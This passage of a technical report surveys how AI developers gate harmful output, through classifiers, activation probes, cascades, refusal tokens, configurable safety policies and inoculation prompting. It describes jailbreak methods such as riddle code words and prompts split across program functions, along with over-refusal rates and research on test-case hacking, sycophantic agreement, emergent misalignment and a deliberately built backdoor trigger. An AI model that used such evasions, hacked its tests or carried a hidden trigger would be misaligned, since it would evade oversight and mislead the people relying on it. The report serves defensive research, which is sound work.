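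With ALTSTEER, Llama offered a safe alternative in 61.1% of its replies to harmful prompts, up from 22.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%. But the share of all Llama replies containing an unsafe alternative also rose, from about 2% to about 13%, a risk that a canned refusal doesn't carry.

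## Classifiers that interrupt a conversation

When a refusal is all that's needed, a developer can stop the reply without changing the model's activations. A separate classifier scores the conversation, and the software blocks the prompt or cuts off the reply if a score passes the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind, which was meant to keep the company's model, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

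### One request, from prompt to interruption

Suppose a user asks how to purify a restricted chemical and hides the request in a long role-play. Before Claude replies, an input classifier, which is a language model fine-tuned for the task, reads the prompt. The software puts the prompt into a template that explains what counts as harmful and breaks off partway through a sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The score is the probability that the classifier gives to the "harmful" ending. If the score is above the threshold, Claude never starts to reply.

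If the role-play gets past the input classifier, Claude begins to write, and an output classifier scores the reply after every token, without access to the prompt. The score estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful, so it can rise before the most harmful part is written. Once the score passes the threshold, the software stops the stream, and the user sees only the text that has already appeared.

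Training has to reflect the fact that a stop is final. If the score spikes at token 50 and then falls again, the reply has still ended at token 50, so what matters is the highest score so far. But training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each reply then provides any correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × max_{s ≤ t} σ(z_s)

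Here z_t is the classifier's raw score, or logit, at token t, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of one half. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A classifier can correctly flag a reply, but only after the user has already seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues tested 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took the replies blocked by the output classifier, cut each one at the token where the classifier's score first passed the threshold, and used a language model to judge the remaining text. This text was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all 10,000 replies. The software also has to stop the reply promptly once the classifier fires. During a public test of an earlier version, a bug let users receive up to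 128 more tokens after that point.

### From written rules to training data

Real requests for help with chemical weapons are too rare to supply much training data, so Sharma and colleagues generated the data from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The forbidden part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

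The allowed part includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap or fermentation works, and unrelated subjects, such as making a sandwich. It also includes some plainly harmful requests, such as creating a fake ID or a phishing scam. The classifier should let these through because it targets only chemical weapons.

A version of Claude without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, then both harmful and harmless replies. Another prompted model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them, changing the system prompt and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The original labels still apply, since the meaning is supposed to stay the same. The developers also add harmless conversations collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and run the process again.

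Including examples from the allowed part of the list helped spare harmless users and also improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false alarms within a limit, so a classifier that flags soap-making as weapons production needs a higher threshold, which makes it miss more real attacks.

Adding training examples near the boundary didn't always help. For a later version of the classifier, Sharma and colleagues dropped examples from automated attacks, because the supposedly harmless ones were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels unreliable. They also got better results by starting from a model with no safety training. A model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn that before it can apply a narrower rule.

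The classifiers also learned to block attempts to set up a secret code with the model, whatever the code was for. This seems to have caused false positives for programmers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, warns that harmless encoded strings can set off the filters, including the hexadecimal identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code, as can long system prompts with complicated conditions. The page suggests that customers build a fallback that automatically retries blocked requests with the older Sonnet 4.

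### What the first system cost

An early prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the allowed list, retrained the classifiers and chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within set limits. For example, false alarms could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

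The improved system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the estimate is fairly imprecise. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Conversations averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so input made up about 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed.

The refusal rate also varied widely by subject. Claude itself refused 3.6% of chemistry-related questions from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer harmless questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones knew too little chemistry to tell advanced but harmless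 work from dangerous work.

### Why a reply has to be judged with its prompt

An output classifier that doesn't read the prompt can miss harm that the prompt makes obvious. In a riddle described by Cunningham and colleagues, the user asks how to make "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", with clues that identify these as hydrochloric acid, hydrogen and salt, respectively. The model answers in the same terms. On its own, the answer resembles poetry, but the clues show that it is a chemistry procedure. Other users told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

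Input classifiers can miss a forbidden question when a user breaks it into fragments, scatters them through the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to join them and answer. The prompt then looks like code. The harm often becomes easier to detect once the model starts to reply, because the model has to put the fragments back together.

An exchange classifier evaluates the reply together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would, and then keeps scoring as the reply grows, a batch of tokens at a time. It doesn't need to reprocess the prompt for each batch, because the software stores the earlier computation. Cunningham and colleagues kept running their input classifier during the reply instead of training a new model.

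Human attackers found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often as in one with separate input and output classifiers. But the new system needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the replies as well as the prompts.

### A first stage that escalates instead of refusing

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. In a cascade, a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. If the second classifier judges an exchange harmless, the conversation continues. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra compute rather than blocking the user's answer, as it would in a single-stage system.

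Under the rule given earlier in this report, a gate should fire more readily when a false alarm does less harm, and a false alarm at the first stage does very little. A miss at that stage is as harmful as ever, because the second stage never examines an exchange that the first lets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of examples from their earlier attack data.

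Their first cascade had two text classifiers. The first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second-stage model and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second-stage model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, about 77% of which goes to the first stage.

The whole system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. But a newer, better-optimized second-stage model accounted for a factor of 3, which leaves roughly a factor of 2 for the cascade. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, a cascade can reduce compute at most threefold, however rarely it escalates. To reduce it much further, Cunningham and colleagues needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

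### A probe that runs on every token

The guarded model already computes activations for every token it reads or writes, and a linear probe reuses them. At token t, the probe multiplies each entry of the activations ψ_t by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The probability of harm is σ(z_t). For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

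In this plain form, the probe is too easily set off by single tokens. A dangerous-sounding word can produce a very high score in a harmless sentence, and one high score is enough to stop a reply. Cunningham and colleagues fixed this by averaging the logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

The probe's scores are averaged over a window of M = 16 tokens, so a high probability of harm requires sustained evidence. Suppose that one token scores 20 and the 15 before it score −4 each. Without smoothing, the probability of harm at that token is nearly 100%, but the average score is (20 − 60) / 16 = −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. If 16 tokens in a row score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. Much longer windows did worse in tests, presumably because they also average away short harmful passages. In deployment, the software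 uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels cause a problem that averaging doesn't solve. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two replies might begin with the same paragraph, but only one goes on to give weapons instructions. That paragraph is then labeled "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe's score for it toward 50%, although there is nothing wrong with it.

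The solution was to weight the tokens unequally in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

loss = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is near zero when the prediction matches the label and large when the prediction is confidently wrong. The first formula is a softmax, which gives most of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores. The temperature τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how concentrated the weight is on those tokens.

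If a reply has three scored positions with z̄ values of −4, −4 and 3, the softmax gives the last position 99.8% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 3.0 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights penalize the probe for its low scores on the harmless opening. Softmax weights mostly ignore the opening, since the probe's score was high once the harm appeared. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and softmax weights make the penalty for it about three times as large. The larger penalty suits the probe's intended use, where one false alarm is enough to interrupt an otherwise fine reply. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

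Cunningham and colleagues also gave the probe activations from every layer, concatenated into one vector. The steering methods in the previous section often use a single layer, which may not contain all the information a classifier could use. On a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of harmful replies when it used all layers and more when it used fewer.

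On the same exchanges, the probe did better than the small first-stage text classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one, but the probe flagged more harmless science requests. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but a threshold chosen on everyday conversations doesn't control the false-alarm rate among biologists and chemists. These errors are tolerable if the probe is only a first stage, but as the only classifier it would wrongly refuse more scientists.

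### Adding the probe's score to the classifier's

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange as the reply is written. If its score passes the first threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The decision then depends on both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −4. The final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the classifier narrowly outweighs the probe. If the classifier had given a less confident logit of −2, the final score would have been 0.75.

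Averaging two scores helps only if they are wrong on different exchanges. If each score's error has variance s² and the two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their plain average has variance s² × (1 + ρ) / 2. With ρ = 1, the average is no better than either score alone. With ρ = 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, and with ρ = 0 it falls by half.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a text classifier ranked the same jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. The text classifiers are separate language models that work from the words of the conversation, while the probe works from the internal state of the model that is answering. Their errors are still only partly independent, because they were all trained on the same kind of synthetic exchanges and can all miss what the constitution doesn't cover.

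Pairing the probe with the text classifier caught more attacks than pairing two text classifiers, and it used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used to compare the pairs, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights did almost as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on tuning the weights.

### Comparing the four systems

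Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real conversations without affecting them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

The escalation rate also accounts for most of the reduction in compute. The probe uses almost no compute, so the whole system needs about 5.5% of the compute required to run the second-stage classifier on everything. The earlier cascade needed about 43%, roughly eight times as much. Combined with the earlier 5.4-fold reduction, the final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute for traffic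 to Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model.

| System | Compute, with the last generation at 100 | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (last generation) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system would refuse about 5,000 out of 10 million requests, compared with about 3,600 for the cascade of two text classifiers. But it costs an eighth as much to run as the cascade, and human attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often than in any of the other three systems. The probe may contribute to the extra refusals, because it tends to flag harmless science and has slightly more than half the weight in the final score. Some of the difference may also be due to the traffic, since the four systems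 guarded different models at different times.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured. The drop is only about a third when compared with the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design. The reduction in compute is a much stronger result than the reduction in refusals.

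### OpenAI's filter asks about the topic first

OpenAI also used a cascade for GPT-5, its main model of 2025. Whereas Anthropic's probe screens for harm, OpenAI's first tier was a fast classifier that determined only whether a message was about biology. If it was, a second model reasoned about which category in a list of biological threats the content belonged to, if any. The list distinguished between help with weapons, high-risk laboratory assistance and general scientific explanation. The system checked user messages, calls to outside tools and the model's final replies.

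The first tier only has to recognize a topic, which is easier than recognizing an intention. It should escalate both a vaccine researcher's conversation and an attacker's, so it doesn't have to distinguish them. The drawback is that the second tier, which uses more compute, has to process every biology conversation, including students' homework. This is practical if biology makes up a small share of traffic, but this approach would work less well for detecting dangerous requests within a very common subject such as programming.

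OpenAI published error rates for each tier:

| Tier | Recall (share of target content caught) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Both tiers have to flag content before the system blocks it, so anything that either tier misses gets through. If the two recall figures applied to the same content and the errors were independent, the pair would catch about 80% of it. The real figure is probably higher on ordinary attacks, because OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI said it had favored recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

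OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later version that covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. The first tier now combines text classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, and any of them can escalate a message. Unlike the text classifiers, the activation classifiers need separate training for each model because activation patterns differ.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also made its software pause a reply when an activation classifier detects signs that harmful content may be coming. A separate, slower model then checks the content, and the reply resumes if the check finds no harm. A false alarm therefore causes a short wait, and the user doesn't receive more of a dangerous reply during the check.

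### Google's probes and very long prompts

The probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Google's Gemini read only the user's prompt. The main difficulty was the length of the prompts, since Gemini accepts around a million tokens. Training on such long prompts is slow and expensive, so they trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested whether these probes still worked on long ones. In the test, a harmful request might be a few lines at the start or end of several entire code repositories.

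Averaging a probe's score over the whole prompt works badly when a short harmful passage appears in a very long prompt. If 200 tokens in a million-token prompt are harmful and score 10 each, while the rest score −1, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no harmful tokens. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but among a million harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

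| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a learned weighted average over all tokens) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Training directly on long prompts gave slightly better results in this table but cost 22 times as much. Anthropic's probe makes a similar compromise. It averages over short stretches of text, so that no single token can trigger it, and responds to the highest average, so that harmless text elsewhere can't mask a harmful passage.

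Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better probe designs. It tried about 2,500 and arrived on its own at probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens. The best of these performed about as well as the selected probe, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Google's cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score s:

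- If s ≤ τ₁, allow the prompt.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask a language model to decide.
- If s ≥ τ₂, flag the prompt.

Anthropic's final system runs its text classifier before every refusal and then averages the two scores. In Google's design, the probe can flag a prompt on its own when its score is high enough, and in doubtful cases the language model's classification replaces the probe's. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model, gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting, at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, still had a lower error than Flash alone. The margins of error overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

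Flash, the language model at the second stage, also makes many mistakes. It missed the same share of attacks in short prompts as the selected probe, and 13.51% of attacks spread over several turns, about half the probe's share. But it raised false alarms on 14.09% of harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate. Escalating a harmless question from a security professional could therefore make a wrong block more likely, even though escalation reduces errors overall.

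## Training a model to behave differently by situation

Fine-tuning can build a conditional behavior into the model's own weights, unlike activation steering or a separate classifier. The model learns to predict each reply from all the text before it, including the system prompt and any special tokens. If a behavior appears in the training data only alongside a certain cue, the model can learn to link the behavior to that cue, and may change very little when the cue is absent.

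After training, a developer can keep the cue and use it to control the behavior, or remove the cue in the hope that the behavior will disappear too.

### A refusal token with an adjustable threshold

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one for refusing and one for responding. They put the refusal token at the start of every refusal in the training data and the response token at the start of every other reply, then fine-tuned as usual. The model learned to predict one of the two tokens first and then write a matching reply.

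The gate's score is the probability of the refusal token, and the reply begins with that token if the score exceeds a threshold T. An operator can therefore change how readily the model refuses by changing T, without retraining.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general chat data, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which are requests the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. The refusals covered five kinds of reasons, including safety, missing information and questions that treat the model as a person. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 contrast requests.

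| Training and threshold | F1 | Contrast requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only, no special tokens | 0.900 | 31.8% |
| Refusals only, one refusal token | 0.914 | 32.9% |
| Refusals and contrast, no special tokens | 0.918 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and contrast, one refusal token | 0.940 | 13.3% |
| The same, with T = 0.1 | 0.938 | 22.8% |
| Refusals and contrast, five category tokens | 0.935 | 11.6% |
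| The same, with T = 0.1 for two categories | 0.946 | 11.9% |

The F1 scores are inflated because nearly three quarters of the test requests call for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 0.84. The last column is more informative, and there the contrast examples helped more than the token did. Adding the token without the contrast examples did not reduce false refusals.

A separate token for each kind of refusal lets an operator adjust one kind at a time. Lowering the threshold for two categories raised their refusal rates by about 5 and 8 percentage points and barely affected contrast requests. Lowering the threshold on a single shared token raised the false refusal rate from 13.3% to 22.8%.

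Contrast examples also limited the spread of refusals to ordinary questions. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions about events after its training data ended, it began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. As few as 200 refusals in the training data raised the rate. Adding one answerable question about a dated event for each refusal prevented the increase.

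The token doesn't fully determine the reply. After a refusal token, the model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times. In many of those 29 answers, it said that it had no opinions and then summarized what experts think, which is arguably the right reply. After a response token, it answered 277 times and refused 46 times, or about 14% of the time. These refusals are harder to justify, and no threshold can remove them, because the response token had already been selected.

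A user who could insert the response token might bypass the gate, so the service has to keep that token out of user input. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) uses random strings as cues for a similar reason. Each training prompt appears with three replies, labeled positive, negative and rejecting, and each type of reply has its own string. The operator's server adds one of the strings to the system prompt, where users can't see it. A classifier can also choose the string, for example the one for refusals when a prompt looks dangerous. The gate is then outside the model, and only the action is in the weights.

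### A system prompt that lists what is allowed

Controllable safety alignment, or CoSA, lets an approved customer describe a safety policy in ordinary language. A game studio, for example, might want graphic fights and blood but no severed limbs, which a few fixed modes would not cover. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, call the description a safety config and put it in the system prompt, so the same model can serve customers with different rules.

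Putting the policy in the prompt of an ordinary model did not work well. Llama 3.1 8B, already trained for safety, still refused much of what the policy allowed. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped a little, but the gains leveled off at around 15. The model had to learn that the right answer to a request can depend on the policy.

The training recipe, CoSAlign, pairs each request with four configs, which are written descriptions of the risky content a model may produce. The four are chosen so that some allow the request and others don't. Zhang and colleagues sorted risky content into eight categories. A config can allow any subset of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and writing each one with ten templates gives 2,560 configs. GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed then write several replies to each request.

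A reply gets a small penalty for each allowed risk it contains, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for each forbidden risk. Suppose the penalties are 1, 10 and 100, and a config allows violence but forbids hate speech. If a user requests a fight scene full of slurs, a reply with only the fight scores 1, a refusal scores 10, and a reply with both scores 101. The preferred reply must contain no forbidden risk, and the rejected one must have a higher penalty. The small penalty for allowed risks discourages the model from adding violence just because the config permits it.

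This produced 122,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows, where "new" configs involve risk categories held out of training:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpful and allowed, familiar configs | Helpful but forbidden, familiar configs | Helpful and allowed, new configs | Helpful but forbidden, new configs |
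|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt only | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| After the first stage | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| After both stages | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The first stage mostly taught the model to be helpful, and the second taught it to respect the limits. Even so, the model gave forbidden help more than twice as often as it had before training. Zhang and colleagues' overall score adds a reply's helpfulness if the config allows the content and subtracts it if not, so one forbidden reply cancels one equally helpful allowed reply. That weighting may be reasonable for swearing in a video game, but it would be far too lenient for weapons.

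On 200 prompts that specialists had written for five realistic customers, human graders found 77% of the model's replies helpful and allowed by the customer's config, and 8% helpful but forbidden. The model did worst on requests that the config allowed only in part. Some of its better replies changed the content instead of refusing. For example, when it was asked for a story about someone opening a bar, under the config of a publisher in the Arab world, it wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

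Whoever writes the config controls when the model's safety behaviors apply. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model's provider review each config and that end users never have direct access to the configurable model.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting is meant for training data that teach something useful along with a flaw. The developer adds a prompt instructing the model to show the flaw, trains on the data as usual, and then uses the model without the prompt.

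Suppose a developer wants a model that writes Spanish with normal capitalization, but the only available training data are in all-caps Spanish. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Inoculation Prompting* by rewriting the solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems in all-caps Spanish. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these solutions, it answered even unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. They then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always capitalize your responses" before every example. Without the prompt, the new model answered unrelated questions in Spanish with almost no capitals.

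The training loss gives some idea of why this could work. Suppose that before training, the model would write capitals with a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt and 95% when asked to. It would write Spanish with a probability of 1% in either case. The loss for each habit is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

| Habit | Loss under an ordinary prompt | Loss when the prompt asks for capitals |
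|---|---|---|
| Writing in capitals | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Writing in Spanish | 4.6 | 4.6 |

When the prompt asks for capitals, learning to write in capitals would barely reduce the loss, so most of the change in the weights goes toward writing in Spanish.

The reverse also worked. After training with a prompt that asked for Spanish, GPT-4.1 wrote in English and often in capitals, but it learned to use capitals less well than without the prompt. Tan and colleagues did not see this side effect in Qwen2.5-7B. They also trained a model on equal numbers of Spanish and French replies, and it used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added a prompt asking for Spanish to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably replied in French.

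### Test-case hacking

A more practical problem is code written only to pass its tests. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2 7B on solutions to simple Python problems. Each problem came with one visible test, and the solutions just returned the value that test checked for. The researchers counted a solution as correct if it also passed two hidden tests, and as a hack if it passed only the visible one.

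Four inoculation prompts told the model, in different ways, to write code that worked only on the given test. Training with any of them led to less hacking and more correct solutions than training without one. With two of the four, the trained model solved more problems than it had before training, even though every solution it trained on was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions. When half the training solutions were correct, models trained with any of the four prompts did better than the original model.

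The effect is specific to the behavior the prompt requests. In another experiment, the training data showed a model praising users and agreeing with their answers to mathematics problems. Those answers were always correct, but the trained model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Prompts requesting praise reduced the praise but not the agreement with wrong answers. Prompts instructing the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced that agreement, but changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one of them much less effective.

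### Broad misalignment and backdoors

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow flaw can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced it with three datasets: insecure code, replies that game a stated scoring rule, and unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They tested each model on eight open-ended questions, asking each question 100 times, and repeated the training three times.

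One prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," nearly eliminated the broad misalignment from all three datasets. As the experiment intended, the models kept the narrow habit, so those trained on insecure code still wrote it. A prompt that described the insecure code also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 6% in models whose training data had led them to identify as Hitler, and some prompts brought the misalignment back.

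A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior. Tan and colleagues built one by training a model on 6,000 insecure code examples that contained a special string and 6,000 secure examples that didn't. The model was misaligned when the string was present and behaved normally otherwise. They then trained with a prompt that described the assistant as one that is malicious only when it sees an unusual token. This largely disabled the backdoor. The prompt didn't name the token, and the developers didn't need to know which examples were poisoned, but they did have to suspect the right kind of trigger. The unconditional "malicious, evil" prompt was much less effective, probably because it was accurate for only half the data.

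That explanation conflicts with the coding result, in which inoculation worked well on data that were half correct. Members of both teams noticed this conflict in the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, the two groups' joint announcement, but did not resolve it.

### How much of the change carries over

Wichers and colleagues put the proposed mechanism into a formula:

change without the prompt = k × (T* − T_s)

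T* is the level of a trait in the training data, and T_s is the level that the inoculation prompt produces before training. The difference, T* − T_s, is how much of the trait the model still has to learn when the prompt is present, and k is the share of that learning that carries over when the prompt is removed.

In the Spanish example, suppose both traits are at 100 in the training data, and the prompt raises capitals to 90 but leaves Spanish at 0. If k is 0.8, training raises capitals by 0.8 × (100 − 90) = 8 and Spanish by 0.8 × (100 − 0) = 80. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar result for training on preferences, in which the prompt "explains away" the part of the training signal that favors the flaw.

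The formula predicts that prompts work better the more strongly they bring out the flaw before training. Across four experiments, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. This helps in choosing a prompt without a training run, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The formula also predicts that a prompt will interfere with learning the wanted trait if it brings out that trait too. GPT-4.1 mini could still learn playfulness when trained with a prompt for brevity, but a prompt for playfulness stopped it from learning empathy, presumably because playful replies tend to be warm.

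One result doesn't fit the formula. Qwen 2 7B was the model whose hacking the inoculation prompts reduced, but none of those prompts made it hack any tests before training, so T_s was zero and the formula predicts no benefit.

### Limits reported by the developers

To use the method, developers must be able to describe the flaw in advance. The model must also usually show the flaw when prompted, before this training begins. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because safety-trained models refused them. Early tests by Wichers and colleagues suggested that longer training can weaken the protection.

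Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to show the flaw on request. One of the two, Qwen 2.5 7B, hacked more tests when told to and complied more often with a separate set of harmful requests. This result came from a single training run, and two other models trained on hacks became slightly less compliant with those requests. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

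Tan and colleagues found that prompts could still bring out inoculated traits fairly easily. Even a prompt saying that the model writes secure code could trigger broad misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

### Would any fixed prompt do?

A model that always sees the same prompt in training may tie everything it learns to that prompt, which is called conditionalization. Removing the prompt would then make the flaw disappear, even if the prompt had nothing to do with the flaw, but it would also weaken the wanted behavior. Conditionalization corresponds to a low k in the formula. With k at 0.1, Spanish would rise by only 10 points and capitals by 1 in the example above.

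Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by repeating seven experiments from the two original papers, on one of which they had been co-authors. They trained some models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In other runs they replaced the single inoculation prompt with many rewordings, up to thousands, so that the model couldn't depend on one exact text. They graded the evidence for each effect:

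| Experiment | An irrelevant prompt suppressed a trait | The inoculation prompt weakened both traits | Rewording restored some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Gaming a scoring rule | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
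| Python test cases | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic arguments | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Rewording the prompt usually brought back some of the flaw as well. For insecure code, it removed all the protection against broad misalignment. But this doesn't prove the protection came from conditionalization, because varying the prompt may also interfere with real inoculation. Most of the results come from one training run per condition on fairly small models.

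Another problem with some prompts in the original experiments is that they ask for exactly what the training data contain. The loss is then low from the start, and the model learns very little of anything. A prompt asking for insecure code may prevent broad misalignment in this way when the training data are also insecure code.

The original papers had already partly addressed the objection. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, were much less effective than inoculation prompts at preventing hacking. Their measure of how far changes in eight traits carried over to ordinary prompts, k, was usually close to 1. Riché and Warncke found strong conditionalization in a similar experiment, but they used about 10,000 examples instead of about 1,700. The suppression from irrelevant prompts grew with the amount of data, so the larger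 dataset may explain some of the difference.

Riché and Warncke still think the effect of inoculation is mostly real when it works well, although they couldn't say how much of it comes from conditionalization. The placebo and C# controls support their view. A prompt's meaning clearly matters, but an experiment that compares inoculation only with training without a prompt will overstate how much it matters.

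### Adding clean examples under ordinary prompts

If the wanted behavior becomes tied to the inoculation prompt, one remedy is to train the model on some examples of that behavior without that prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of examples that were free of the flaw and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the flaw. They repeated them until the examples made up a quarter of the training data, and used the inoculation prompt on everything else.

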